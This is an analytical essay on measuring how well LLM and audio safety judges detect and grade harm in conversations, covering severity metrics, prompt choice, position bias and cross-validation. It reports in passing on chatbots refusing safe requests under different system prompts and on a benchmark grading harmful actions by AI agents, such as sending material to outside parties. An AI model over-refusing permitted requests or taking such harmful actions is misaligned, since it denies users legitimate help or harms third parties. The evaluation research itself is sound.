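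Detection can be measured the same way, with a separate AUC for each severity level against the safe conversations. For the erratic judge, the five AUCs are 0.64, 0.76, 0.86, 0.92 and 0.96. The steady judge has an AUC of 0.92 at level 1 and more than 0.99 at every other level. The lowest of the five AUCs could replace Sens. Like Sens, it identifies the weakest level, but it takes the spread into account and doesn't depend on the location or scale of the scores.

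These areas would not replace Spec, because a judge that gave 0 to everything unsafe and 1 to everything safe would have an area of 1 at every level without grading harm. For a live filter, the share of unsafe conversations it catches at each level at a fixed false-alarm rate is more relevant than any AUC. Ivry and Watanabe's test set is too small to measure this at a very strict rate, since it has only 100 safe conversations and a false-alarm rate of 1% would depend on one of them.

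### How far apart must two scores be?

Spec counts a pair as correct whether the two drops differ by 0.001 or by 0.5. That is defensible for averages over thousands of conversations, but it would be a mistake to read single scores the same way. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured the size of that mistake in *SafeAtlas-VL*.

SafeAtlas Guard is a judge trained to give images, user requests and chatbot responses a risk score from 0 to 100, where 100 is the riskiest. It calculates the score from the probabilities it assigns to five ordered levels, spaced 25 points apart. To test whether the scores put items in the right order, its developers chose 600 pairs with small, medium and large gaps between their scores. Five people looked at each pair and either picked the riskier item or said the risk was equal, and the most common answer became the human verdict.

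| Gap between the two scores | People agreed with the judge's order | People said the risk was equal | People chose the opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 points | 34.4% | 37.5% | 28.1% |
| 5 to 15 | 52.5% | 27.8% | 19.7% |
| 15 to 30 | 86.8% | 5.5% | 7.7% |
| 30 to 50 | 90.8% | 2.5% | 6.7% |
| 50 or more | 96.6% | 0.7% | 2.7% |

Among pairs that people did not consider equal, they agreed with the judge's order only 55% of the time when the scores differed by less than 5 points, barely better than chance. Agreement became high at a gap of about 15 points, a little over half a level. Wang and colleagues conclude that users should treat small differences in score as uncertainty, not as a ranking.

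Ivry and Watanabe propose choosing a prompt with a high Spec to rank conversations that the judge has already flagged. A high Spec shows that the judge orders the levels correctly on average, but a moderator's queue consists of single conversations, and neighbours in the queue often have nearly equal scores.

The SafeAtlas-VL test may be easier for its judge than a test of severity alone would be. For requests and responses, the training labels come from the verdicts of three other judges. The lowest level means that all three verdicts were "safe", the highest that all three were "unsafe", and the levels between them that the judges disagreed. The score is therefore partly an estimate of how many judges would label an item unsafe. A gap of 50 points or more also usually means that one item is on the safe side of the scale and the other on the unsafe side, so the 96.6% mostly measures how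 well the judge tells safe from unsafe, whereas Spec only compares unsafe levels with one another.

### Measures of ordering and detection without designed levels

Spec requires conversations with known severity levels, which real conversations lack. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) develops two measures that require only safe-or-unsafe labels from other people. The measures are designed for human raters who score harm from 0 to 4, but the formulas would also work for a judge that gives only a few distinct scores.

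Labellers can use different definitions of "unsafe". Some may include mild harm and others only severe harm, and each label counts separately. When the labels come from other raters' scores, Mishra and colleagues set the cutoff at 1, 2, 3 and 4 in turn and average the results. If a rater responds to severity, that rater's higher scores should go with more "unsafe" labels at any cutoff.

The first measure, monotonic precision area, tests whether each step up the scale means more harm. Precision(*s*) is the share of items with a score of exactly *s* that the reference labels call unsafe. For each score, the measure adds up how far its precision exceeds the highest precision reached so far at each lower score:

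$$Y(s) = \sum_{i=0}^{s-1} \left( \text{Precision}(s) - \max_{0 \le j \le i} \text{Precision}(j) \right)$$

The measure is the sum of *Y*(*s*) over all scores, divided by the largest possible sum, which is 6 for a scale from 0 to 4. Negative results count as 0.

For example, suppose 10%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 90% of the items a rater scores 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, respectively, are unsafe. The values of *Y* are 0, 0.1, 0.7, 1.6 and 2.0. Their sum is 4.4, so the measure is 4.4 / 6, or 0.73. For another rater, the shares are 10%, 80%, 80%, 80% and 80%. This rater separates 0 from the other scores, but the items it scores 4 are no more likely to be unsafe than those it scores 1. The sum is 2.8 and the measure is 0.47.

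The second measure, weighted recall area, tests detection:

$$\sum_{s} P(\text{score} < s \mid \text{safe}) \times P(\text{score} = s \mid \text{unsafe})$$

Each term is the chance that an unsafe item gets the score *s* while a safe one gets a lower score. The sum is the chance that a random unsafe item scores strictly higher than a random safe one, which is the AUC without the half credit for ties.

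The two measures detect different faults. Mishra and colleagues simulated 30 raters scoring 1,000 items. When the raters moved some of their higher scores down the scale, the recall measure fell sharply and the precision measure hardly changed. When they gave 0 to most items and random scores above 0 to the severe ones, the precision measure fell sharply, while the recall measure, Kendall's tau and the AUC hardly changed. A rater who separates two groups well can therefore have a high tau over single items without distinguishing degrees of severity within the upper group.

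Mishra and colleagues found the same separation in real ratings of AI-generated images. When experts' labels were the reference, groups of Latinx and East Asian raters had the lowest precision measure, but their recall measure was comparable to that of other groups. When the other crowd raters were the reference, groups of Black raters had the lowest values on both measures. A low value can therefore mean that a group sees harm differently from whoever supplied the labels, and Mishra and colleagues warn against using the measures to exclude anyone. The same caution applies to Spec and its intended order.

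### Should the two numbers become one?

Mishra and colleagues report their measures separately and also combine them into one number with a harmonic mean. Chen and colleagues argue that a judge's two kinds of error should be kept separate. They tested whether judges can tell when a scientific claim goes further than its evidence, by making small edits to sentences and checking whether the verdict changed. They measured invariance, the share of harmless edits (such as new formatting) that left the verdict unchanged, and construct sensitivity, the share of meaningful edits (such as deleting "may" from a claim) that changed it.

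Their argument starts with two useless judges. One always gives the same verdict, so it has perfect invariance and no sensitivity. The other changes its verdict after every edit, so it has perfect sensitivity and no invariance. An equally weighted average of the two measures gives each judge 0.5. If invariance has 70% of the weight, the first judge gets 0.7, which may well be higher than the score of a judge with some ability to tell which edits should change the verdict.

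The argument is weaker against the harmonic mean, which is 0 for both useless judges. But a harmonic mean of 0.45 can come from values of 0.9 and 0.3 or from two values of 0.45, so it doesn't show which kind of error needs fixing.

Averaging Sens and Spec would be even worse, because they are in different units. The nearly flat judge, with scores from 0.30 down to 0.25, would get (0.01 + 1) / 2, or 0.505. A judge with a Sens of 0.30 and a Spec of 0.7 would get 0.50. The nearly flat judge would have the higher average only because Spec takes up more of the range.

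Chen and colleagues also object to comparing judges at a single cutoff each, because a judge can have higher sensitivity just from a looser cutoff. Suppose judge A has a sensitivity of 0.9 and an invariance of 0.1 at its default cutoff, and judge B has 0.1 and 0.95. If B's invariance is 0.05 higher than A's whenever the two have equal sensitivity, B is the better judge. Chen and colleagues therefore compare whole curves, or the sensitivity where invariance is at least 0.90, much as one would compare ROC curves.

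They build these ROC curves by asking each judge for a graded score and applying a range of cutoffs to it, rather than by varying the prompt. To see whether one of Ivry and Watanabe's five prompts makes a better filter than another, we would need each prompt's ROC curve as well as its sensitivity and specificity.

In the matched comparison, the seven judges that Chen and colleagues tested had an average invariance of 0.945 and an average sensitivity of 0.319. The most sensitive, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict after 56% of the meaningful edits. High consistency was weak evidence that a judge would respond to a meaningful edit.

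Unlike Sens and Spec, their measures count changed verdicts on matched pairs of sentences, so they require a cutoff and depend on single scores. Construct sensitivity, as defined, also counts a change in the wrong direction, whereas Sens falls if the score rises when a conversation becomes harmful. None of their measures corresponds to Spec, because the edits have no levels of severity.

The most important difference is that Sens and Spec don't test invariance, which is whether the score stays the same after edits that shouldn't change it. Ivry and Watanabe's main test has no such edits, because every rewritten turn is supposed to be harmful. The rewritten turns also introduced emotions, such as anxiety and frustration, that the original recordings lacked, so a judge that marked down any frustrated speaker could get a positive Sens without recognising harm. If the speakers sounded more upset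 at higher levels, it could get a high Spec too.

The check with resynthesised safe turns is a limited test of invariance because it kept both the words and the emotion the same. Also, larger shifts in opposite directions can mostly cancel out, leaving a small average shift. Safe turns rewritten to sound frustrated or anxious would be a better control.

### Where Sens and Spec are useful

Sens and Spec still have advantages, the first being that neither requires a cutoff. With a measure that did, someone comparing judges before a platform has settled its policy would have to invent one, and the result might depend more on that choice than on the judges. Researchers who use average scores to compare chatbots may never set a cutoff. A measure built on means is appropriate for that purpose, because most of the spread in single scores averages out and so matters much less.

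Sens also exposes a weak level that an overall figure would hide. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) graded the severity of harmful actions by AI agents. Three judges gave exactly the right grade more than 85% of the time, and their average error was less than 0.4 of a level. But all three were weak at L6, the level where an agent sends something to an outside party and a later step makes the harm worse. They detected the first action but missed the escalation. Reporting the weakest level would have revealed this problem despite the high overall agreement.

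Reporting Sens and Spec separately distinguishes detection from grading, which a single correlation over all six levels would mix together. In Ivry and Watanabe's comparison of six audio judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-Omni had almost the same Sens from audio alone, at 0.08 and 0.09. But Gemini's Spec was 1 and Qwen2.5-Omni's was 0.1, even though each judge used its best prompt for that measure. On average, both lowered their scores for harmful speech by about the same small amount at the hardest level, but only Gemini lowered them further as the harm got worse.

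## Does tuning for one measure cost the other?

Moving a cutoff trades missed harm against false alarms but doesn't change Sens or Spec. Changing the prompt changes the scores themselves, so it can raise or lower Sens and Spec in any combination.

### What a cutoff can change

Suppose a judge flags every conversation with a safety score of 0.4 or less, and someone raises the cutoff to 0.6. The judge still flags everything it flagged before, plus any conversation that scores between 0.4 and 0.6, so neither the true-positive rate nor the false-alarm rate can fall. The true-positive rate can rise without raising the false-alarm rate only if no safe conversation scores in that range. This is true of every judge and every test set, which is why a ROC curve never slopes downwards.

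Moving the cutoff doesn't change Sens or Spec, because both are based on the judge's average scores, which don't depend on the cutoff.

### What a prompt can change

Changing a judge's prompt changes the scores it gives to the same conversations. Part of the change is usually in strictness, meaning how readily the model objects to anything at all. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) separates strictness from the ability to tell safe from unsafe. The paper studies chatbots that refuse requests, not judges that score them, but both make a similar decision.

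They gave 13 language models system prompts from eight families, such as prompts to refuse harmful requests and prompts to answer directly where possible. For each model and prompt they recorded *H*, the share of unsafe requests the model refused, and *F*, the share of safe requests it refused. They then calculated

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

where *z* is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. A higher *d′* means that the refusals separate unsafe from safe requests better. A lower *c* means that the model refuses more of both. A change in *c* alone moves the model along one ROC curve, as a new cutoff would, while a rise in *d′* puts it on a better curve.

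The prompts mostly changed *c*. It averaged 0.302 with the refusal prompts and 0.553 with the direct-answer prompts, and was higher with the direct-answer prompts for all 13 models. At these averages and a *d′* of 2.4, a model would refuse 82% of unsafe requests and 7% of safe ones with the refusal prompts, and 74% and 4% with the direct-answer prompts. The effect on *d′* was smaller and varied from model to model. After allowing for differences between models and in how clearly the prompts were worded, the prompt family explained 29% of the remaining variance in *c* and 8% in *d′*.

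Changing the prompt can also make a judge much stricter or more lenient. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same chatbot responses with 12 prompts that all used one definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses that it called harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Even prompts with the same structure and framing but different wording gave results up to 20.1 percentage points apart. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment can't show whether the stricter prompts found more real harm or just flagged more of everything.

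Some prompts do put a judge on a better curve, as Chegini and colleagues' request for 90% certainty did.

Changing a judge's strictness can also raise Sens without making the judge better at finding harm. Adding the same amount to every score leaves Sens unchanged, but scores between 0 and 1 rarely move by equal amounts, because they bunch up near the ends of the scale. For example, a judge might rate safety on an unlimited scale and then convert the rating to a score between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). A safe conversation with a rating of 3 gets a score of 0.95, and a mildly harmful one with a rating of 2 gets 0.88, a drop of 0.07. If a stricter prompt lowers every rating by 2, the scores become 0.73 and 0.50, and the drop triples to 0.23. The judge still ranks the conversations in the same order, so its AUC is unchanged.

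### Three invented prompts

Suppose we try three prompts on one judge and get these score drops:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Sens | Spec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.7 |
| Prompt B | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Prompt C | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1 |

With prompt A, the judge reacts to all harm about equally. It puts two pairs of levels in the wrong order (2 and 3, 4 and 5) and ties levels 2 and 5, so Spec is 0.7. With prompt B, the judge barely reacts to the mildest harm but ranks all the levels correctly.

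Prompt C has the Sens of A and the Spec of B, so nothing in the definitions makes one measure fall when the other rises. Detection and grading would seem to compete if only A and B were tried. If real prompts tend to resemble A or B, the tradeoff comes from those prompts and judges, and a better prompt might avoid it.

The definitions force a conflict at one extreme. Sens can be at most the average score for safe conversations, and at that maximum every unsafe conversation scores 0, all five levels tie, and Spec is 0. Just below the maximum, a judge can still order the levels perfectly, but a little noise could reverse them. If the safe average is 0.80 and Sens is 0.70, for example, the five drops have to fit between 0.70 and 0.80. The judges that Ivry and Watanabe tested were far below the maximum, though. From audio alone, MERaLiON gave safe conversations an average score of 0.67, and its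 Sens was 0.23.

### The five real prompts

Ivry and Watanabe tried their five prompts in 24 configurations, each combining a judge, an input type and a transcript source. For each one, they used cross-validation to choose the prompt with the highest Sens and, separately, the prompt with the highest Spec.

The curves of score drop against severity had different shapes for the two sets of prompts. With the prompts chosen for Sens, scores dropped even for mild harm, but the differences between levels were compressed, as with prompt A. With the prompts chosen for Spec, scores moved little at the mild levels, as with prompt B.

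Within a single configuration, Sens differed by up to 0.4 between the best and worst prompts, and Spec by up to 0.27. The 0.4 difference in Sens is larger than the gap between the best and worst judges in the main comparison.

| Prompt | Configurations where it had the highest Sens | Configurations where it had the highest Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot (scored examples) | 9 | 3 |
| Chain-of-thought (step-by-step analysis) | 7 | 3 |
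| Basic | 5 | 9 |
| Calibrated (typical dialogue scores about 0.75) | 3 | 0 |
| Rubric (a table of score ranges) | 0 | 9 |

The wording of two prompts may explain part of this pattern. In the few-shot prompt, a chat about lunch scores 0.95 and someone venting about a coworker scores 0.70, so a judge that copied these examples would lower its score by 0.25 for a mild complaint. The rubric prompt puts harmless talk at 0.90 to 1.00 and minor negative emotions at 0.75 to 0.89. A judge that used the middle of each range would lower its score by only 0.13 for the same complaint.

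The rubric could also help with grading, because it has separate ranges for threats and explicit violence, which roughly match levels 4 and 5. The few-shot prompt has only one example of explicit harm. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the basic and chain-of-thought prompts also did well without any scored examples or ranges.

Zhang's results are a reason not to generalise from these counts. Rewording a prompt without changing its type shifted the share of responses judged harmful by up to 10.8 percentage points, averaged over six chatbots, while the average difference between types was 2 to 3 points. Ivry and Watanabe wrote one version of each prompt, so another version of the few-shot prompt might do better or worse than theirs.

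### Is there really a trade-off?

The best prompt for Sens differed from the best prompt for Spec in 14 of the 24 configurations. Ivry and Watanabe conclude that one prompt rarely optimises both measures, and that the choice of prompt shifts a judge towards either catching unsafe content or preserving the order of severity.

However, different winners are weak evidence of a trade-off. If Sens and Spec were unrelated, and each of the five prompts were equally likely to be best on either, the winners would differ in four-fifths of configurations. That is about 19 of the 24, more than the 14 where they actually differed.

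The count is harder to interpret because the 24 configurations aren't independent. Nine of the ten matches come from the three audio judges working from transcripts alone, and each of these judges is counted three times because there were three versions of the transcripts. If we count each combination of judge and input type once, the winners match in about 3 cases out of 10, where chance would give 2. We would expect this if the two measures were unrelated, whereas a conflict between them would push the number of matches towards zero.

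A conflict is more plausible when the judge receives audio. The winners differed in 11 of the 12 configurations with audio, but they also differed in all three configurations of text-only LLaMA.

The paper doesn't report the Spec of the prompt chosen for Sens, or the Sens of the prompt chosen for Spec, so we can't directly measure how much tuning for one lowers the other. The ranges across prompts show that choosing the best prompt for Sens can lower Spec by at most 0.27, and choosing the best prompt for Spec can lower Sens by at most 0.4. The counts of winners are compatible with a loss of 0.27, which would be nearly three of the ten pairs of levels, and with a loss of 0.02, which would hardly matter.

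### Results for each judge

Differences between judges give another way to look for a trade-off. These are the highest values that Ivry and Watanabe report for each judge on the full set of conversations, using exact transcripts wherever the judge had a transcript:

| Judge | Highest Sens | Highest Spec |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.457 (transcript) | 0.941 (transcript) |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.280 (audio and transcript) | 0.824 (transcript) |
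| Qwen2-Audio | 0.231 (audio and transcript) | 0.800 (audio and transcript) |
| MERaLiON | 0.23 (audio) | 0.937 (transcript) |

LLaMA has the highest value on both measures, although its lead over MERaLiON in Spec is well within the margin of error. A judge that detects more can therefore also grade at least as well. But LLaMA reached its Sens of 0.457 with the basic prompt and its Spec of 0.941 with the rubric, so there may be no single setting that achieves both.

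Changing the input can also improve one measure without harming the other. Adding audio to Qwen2-Audio's transcripts raised its Spec from 0.667 to 0.800 and left its Sens almost unchanged, at 0.231 against 0.229. For MERaLiON, the choice of input was a trade-off, because Sens was highest with audio alone and Spec with transcripts alone.

Ivry and Watanabe also compared six audio judges, including three newer ones. Each cell below shows Sens with the best prompt for Sens, followed by Spec with the best prompt for Spec.

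| Judge | Transcript | Audio | Audio and transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| MERaLiON | 0.204 / 1 | 0.169 / 1 | 0.198 / 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.080 / 1 | 0.080 / 1 | 0.066 / 1 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.037 / 1 | −0.064 / 0.8 | 0.048 / 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.028 / 0.3 | 0.089 / 0.1 | 0.090 / 0 |
| Qwen2-Audio | −0.015 / 1 | 0.011 / 0.9 | −0.114 / 0.9 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | −0.126 / 0 | −0.158 / 0 | −0.109 / 0 |

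Gemini orders the levels perfectly with every input, but its smallest drops are only 0.07 to 0.08. MERaLiON also orders them perfectly, with drops two to three times as large, so good grading doesn't require drops as small as Gemini's.

Qwen2.5-Omni shows the opposite pattern. Its drops are similar to Gemini's, but it rarely orders the severity levels correctly. Ivry and Watanabe interpret this as the judge detecting harm without reliably mapping it onto severity. The failure looks more systematic than that, because random grading would give a Spec of about 0.5, while Qwen2.5-Omni has a Spec of 0 with audio and transcripts, even with its best prompt. Unless some averages are exactly equal, it gave the more severe level the higher safety score in every pair. In that case, its smallest drop is probably at level 5, so its Sens of 0.09 would measure its response to the worst harm in the test.

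MiniCPM also has a Spec of 0, and its negative Sens means it rated at least one level of harm as safer than the original conversations. A judge that read the scale backwards, with 1 as the most dangerous, would produce the same results. That explanation is worth ruling out before concluding that MiniCPM can't detect harm.

### Two sets of results that don't match

Three judges appear in both tables, some with very different values. Qwen2-Audio's Sens on exact transcripts is 0.229 in the full evaluation and −0.015 in the six-judge comparison, while its Spec is 0.667 in the first and 1 in the second. Audio Flamingo 3's Sens with audio and transcripts is 0.280 in one and 0.048 in the other. MERaLiON changes least, from 0.23 to 0.169 with audio alone.

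The paper calls the first set a "full corpus-wide evaluation" and the second a "compact modality profile", but doesn't explain why the two differ. Sampling error is too small to account for the difference. For Qwen2-Audio with audio and transcripts, the 95% interval for Sens runs from 0.211 to 0.252 in the full evaluation and from −0.15 to −0.08 in the compact profile.

Averaging can't explain the larger Sens values in the full evaluation either. The Spec values there seem to be averages over subsets of the conversations, and noise within small subsets could explain why they are lower. But averaging Sens the same way can only make it smaller, apart from small effects of unequal subset sizes. For example, suppose the drops at two levels are 0.1 and 0.3 in one subset, and 0.3 and 0.1 in another. Sens is 0.1 in each subset, so the average is 0.1, but the pooled drops are both 0.2, so the pooled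 Sens is 0.2. The two sets of values probably come from different conversations, prompts or scoring procedures.

Until someone explains the gap, it is safest to compare judges only within one table. Gemini's 0.066 looks poor next to Qwen2-Audio's 0.231 from the full evaluation, but Gemini is well ahead of Qwen2-Audio in the six-judge comparison. LLaMA isn't in that comparison, so we can't reliably tell how it ranks against Gemini.

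### High Sens and position bias

The clearest cost that Ivry and Watanabe associate with high Sens is in stability, not in Spec. A stable judge reacts to a harmful turn in the same way wherever it comes in the conversation. They measure this with position bias. For conversations with ℓ turns, it is the Sens when the harm is in turn *k* minus the Sens when the harm is in the first turn:

$$\text{PB}_{\text{Sens}}^{(\ell,k)} = \text{Sens}^{(\ell,k)} - \text{Sens}^{(\ell,1)}$$

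A second version replaces Sens with Spec. The main analysis averages the absolute difference between the first and last turns over conversations of 3 to 10 turns.

| Judge and input (exact transcripts) | Sens | Average position bias in Sens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio, transcript | 0.229 | 0.029 |
| Qwen2-Audio, audio and transcript | 0.231 | 0.294 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.280 | 0.070 |
| LLaMA, transcript | 0.457 | 0.310 |

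LLaMA's Sens is twice that of Qwen2-Audio working from transcripts, but its position bias is more than ten times as large. A Sens of about 0.61 for harm in one position and 0.30 in the other would match the reported average difference. In that case, LLaMA's Sens in the weaker position would be little better than Audio Flamingo 3's overall Sens. The average ignores the sign of the difference, so it doesn't show which position is weaker.

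Random variation adds something to these figures, because absolute differences can't cancel out and there were only about a dozen conversations of each length. But Qwen2-Audio's figure is only 0.029 on the same conversations, so chance is unlikely to explain much of a figure near 0.3.

High Sens doesn't cause the instability by itself. When Qwen2-Audio got audio as well as transcripts, its Sens rose by 0.002, but its position bias grew tenfold. Ivry and Watanabe suggest that a long conversation competes for a judge's attention and that combining audio with text makes this worse, but they didn't test this.

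The order of severity was more stable. LLaMA had the highest Spec. Its average position bias in Spec was 0.141, compared with 0.037 for MERaLiON with audio alone and about 0.016 for Audio Flamingo 3 with audio and transcripts.

For users who need stability, Ivry and Watanabe recommend local scoring, in which the judge scores each turn individually instead of the whole conversation. This should work well on their test set, where all the harm is in one turn. It would work less well when the harm depends on context. For example, "go ahead, see what happens", an example line from their slides, could be encouragement or a threat depending on what came before.

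### Detecting with one prompt and ranking with another

If no single prompt is best at both tasks, a platform could use two. Ivry and Watanabe propose using a prompt chosen for Sens to catch unsafe conversations and, optionally, a second one chosen for Spec to rank the flagged conversations by severity. They didn't test this.

The first stage needs a cutoff, and Sens doesn't supply one, so it would be better to choose the first prompt by its true-positive rate at an acceptable false-alarm rate.

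A different problem arises in the second stage, where most flagged conversations may be safe. Suppose the first stage catches 97% of unsafe conversations and flags 15% of safe ones. With 100 unsafe conversations and 9,900 safe ones, it flags 97 unsafe and 1,485 safe, so 94% of the moderators' queue is false alarms. The second prompt would help most by moving those to the bottom. Spec doesn't take safe conversations into account, so a prompt chosen for its Spec might be bad at this.

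Spec also measures how a judge orders all the conversations at each level, but the flagged ones aren't typical of their level. A mildly harmful conversation usually gets flagged because the judge scored it as more harmful than it was. For example, a judge's average scores might fall from 0.70 at level 1 to 0.30 at level 5, with a standard deviation of 0.20 at each level. If it flags everything scored 0.60 or below, the flagged conversations average 0.47 at level 1 and 0.27 at level 5. The gap between the mildest and most severe levels halves, and the gap between levels 1 and 2 shrinks from 0.10 to 0.03. A second prompt would avoid this only if it didn't make the same errors as the first.

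A platform could go further and let the second prompt clear conversations that the first one flagged. Medicine has long used tests this way. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change* describes the approach for HIV, where a highly specific test checks the positive results from a highly sensitive one. If the two tests' errors are independent, their true-positive rates multiply, and so do their false-alarm rates.

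Suppose the second prompt has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Together the two prompts would catch 0.97 × 0.90, or 87%, of unsafe conversations and flag 0.15 × 0.05, or 0.75%, of safe ones. In the example above, false alarms would fall from 1,485 to about 74, but about ten more unsafe conversations would be missed.

Independence is unlikely when both stages use the same judge. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* points out that independence is often assumed mainly because it simplifies the mathematics, and that real test results may be correlated. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* considers a positive correlation more plausible for a repeated test and recommends trying a range of values for it. *Agentic Security* (2026) argues that two AI stages from one model family that differ only in their prompts tend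 to fail on the same inputs, but it offers no measurements.

At worst, the second prompt flags only conversations that the first would also flag. The combination then catches 90 unsafe conversations and raises 495 false alarms, the same as the second prompt alone. The first stage would save money if it were cheaper to run, but two prompts for the same judge cost about the same.

*Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a working system at TikTok whose two stages differ much more. The first stage uses little compute. It compares new videos with a bank of known high-risk ones and removes 97.5% of the traffic. A multimodal language model, trained on moderation decisions, then examines the rest. In live tests on 12 types of violation, precision rose by 19% and the number of videos the system acted on rose by 41%. The researchers acknowledge that limitations in the first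 stage can still cause the system to miss violations. Their results support two-stage moderation in general, but the second stage makes a yes-or-no decision and doesn't rank by severity.

A fair test of a single judge with two prompts would have people rank a sample of flagged conversations, including false alarms, and check whether the second prompt's ranking is closer to theirs than the first prompt's. The test wouldn't apply to the 10 configurations where one prompt was best for both Sens and Spec, because the second stage would repeat the first.

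## How does cross-validation choose the operating point?

Ivry and Watanabe used cross-validation only to choose among their five prompts and set no numerical cutoff. Cross-validation can also choose a cutoff, and it can go wrong in mostly the same ways.

### The procedure for prompts

For one configuration, the procedure is:

1. Score the 100 safe conversations and their 24,000 unsafe variants with each of the five prompts.
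2. Split the 100 source conversations into five folds of 20, and put every variant in the same fold as its source.
3. Set one fold aside. On the other four, calculate Sens and Spec for each prompt.
4. Pick the prompt with the highest Sens and, separately, the prompt with the highest Spec.
5. On the fold set aside, calculate the Sens of the first pick and the Spec of the second.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each of the other folds.

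The judge's weights never change, so only step 1 takes much compute. It produces about 120,500 scores per configuration, and the later steps are arithmetic on the stored scores. Textbooks call the four remaining folds the training part because a model usually trains on them. This procedure uses them to choose the operating point without training a model, so "selection part" is a better name.

The result applies to only one configuration. With transcripts from Whisper, a speech-recognition model, LLaMA's best prompt changed from basic to calibrated for Sens and from rubric to basic for Spec. Ivry and Watanabe therefore suggest choosing again whenever the source of the transcripts changes. A new prompt didn't make up for the worse transcripts, and LLaMA's Sens still fell from 0.457 to 0.282 with the larger of the two Whisper models they tried.

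### Why all variants of a conversation stay in one fold

Each source conversation has 240 variants on average. Any two variants of the same ten-turn conversation share at least eight turns word for word.

If we ignored this and split the 24,000 variants into five folds at random, a typical conversation would have about 48 variants in the held-out fold and 192 in the selection part. The held-out fold would then contain almost nothing new, a problem called leakage. A prompt might happen to work well on these 100 conversations, perhaps because it reacts strongly to a topic that several of them share. We would select that prompt, see it do just as well on the held-out fold, and wrongly conclude that it works on new conversations.

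Grouped cross-validation keeps related samples from being split between the training data and the held-out fold. *Cross-validation*, a guide for the Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, uses the example of a medical data set with several samples from each patient. Testing whether a model works on new patients requires that every patient in the held-out fold be absent from the training data. The library's GroupKFold function makes such splits, and StratifiedGroupKFold also keeps the mix of classes as similar as possible across folds. Ivry and Watanabe's data hardly need the second function, because every conversation supplies equal numbers of variants at each unsafe level. Real transcripts often would need it, because one persistent attacker can produce dozens of unsafe conversations and no safe ones.

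Leakage does less damage when choosing a prompt than when training a judge, because a model with billions of parameters can memorise a conversation, while a choice among five prompts can't carry much information about any one conversation.

Near-duplicates also make a data set look larger than it is. If the scores of two variants from the same source have a correlation of ρ, and each source has *m* variants, then *n* variants tell us as much about an average as

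$$\frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

independent conversations. With 240 variants per source and a correlation of only 0.1, the 24,000 variants are worth about 960.

Grouping prevents leakage between folds only if the group labels are right. The list of source conversations in Ivry and Watanabe's appendix contains five IDs twice, so it names 95 different conversations instead of 100. This may be a copying error. If those five conversations were in the data twice under separate labels, most of the pairs would have been split across folds, causing a small leak.

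### How stable were the picks?

All five selection parts led to the same prompt in 22 of the 24 configurations for Sens and in 23 for Spec. These are the exceptions:

| Measure | Judge and input | Picks |
|---|---|---|
| Sens | MERaLiON, exact transcript | step-by-step 4, basic 1 |
| Sens | Audio Flamingo 3, audio and Whisper-Large transcript | basic 3, few-shot 2 |
| Spec | LLaMA, Whisper-Base transcript | basic 4, rubric 1 |

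In each of these cases, Ivry and Watanabe recommend the prompt with the most picks.

Five matching picks are weaker evidence than five independent ones would be, because any two selection parts share 60 of their 80 conversations. If two prompts were equally good on average and differed only by normally distributed noise, five independent samples would all favour the same prompt about 6% of the time, but five overlapping selection parts would do so about 53% of the time. A unanimous result for one configuration could therefore easily occur when the prompts are tied. Ties are a much less likely explanation for unanimity in 22 or 23 of the 24 configurations, even though the configurations aren't independent. Most of the winners therefore probably do have a real advantage on this data set, but the picks don't show how large it is.

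Basic's 3–2 win over few-shot on Sens for Audio Flamingo with Whisper-Large transcripts looks like a near tie, because few-shot had the highest Sens with exact transcripts and with those from the smaller Whisper model. The split affects how often Sens and Spec conflict, since this was the only configuration with audio where one prompt won on both measures. If one more selection part had favoured few-shot, the winners would have differed in all 12 configurations with audio, and in 15 of the 24 overall.

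When all five picks are the same prompt, cross-validation also doesn't correct for luck. Every held-out conversation gets its score from that prompt, so pooling the five folds gives exactly the Sens that the prompt has on the full data set.

Luck inflated the best prompt's result very little. The 95% interval for LLaMA's Sens implies a standard error of about 0.011. If all five prompts were equally good and their errors were independent, the best result would overestimate Sens by about 0.013 on average. The real figure should be smaller, because the prompts score the same conversations and so share much of the noise. By comparison, differences between prompts were as large as 0.4.

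### What small folds do to Sens and Spec

Each fold has 20 safe conversations. If their scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, the safe mean has a standard error of 0.022. An error in the safe mean shifts all five drops equally, so it adds noise to Sens without biasing it.

Errors in the unsafe means do cause a bias, because Sens takes the smallest drop and so tends to select whichever level had bad luck. If $\hat{\Delta}_i$ is the measured drop at level *i*, then

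$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_i \hat{\Delta}_i\right] \le \min_i \mathbb{E}\left[\hat{\Delta}_i\right]$$

For example, suppose the true drop is 0.20 at all five levels and each drop measured on held-out data has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The smallest of the five measured drops will average 0.177. The selection part has four times as many conversations, so its errors are half as large and the smallest drop averages 0.188. The prompt therefore appears to lose 0.011 on held-out data, although it works equally well there. The bias is largest for prompts that produce nearly equal drops across levels, and it almost disappears when one level is clearly the hardest to detect.

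Pooling the held-out scores from all five folds before taking the minimum would remove most of this bias. Ivry and Watanabe don't explain how they combined their folds, so their Sens values may be slightly too low.

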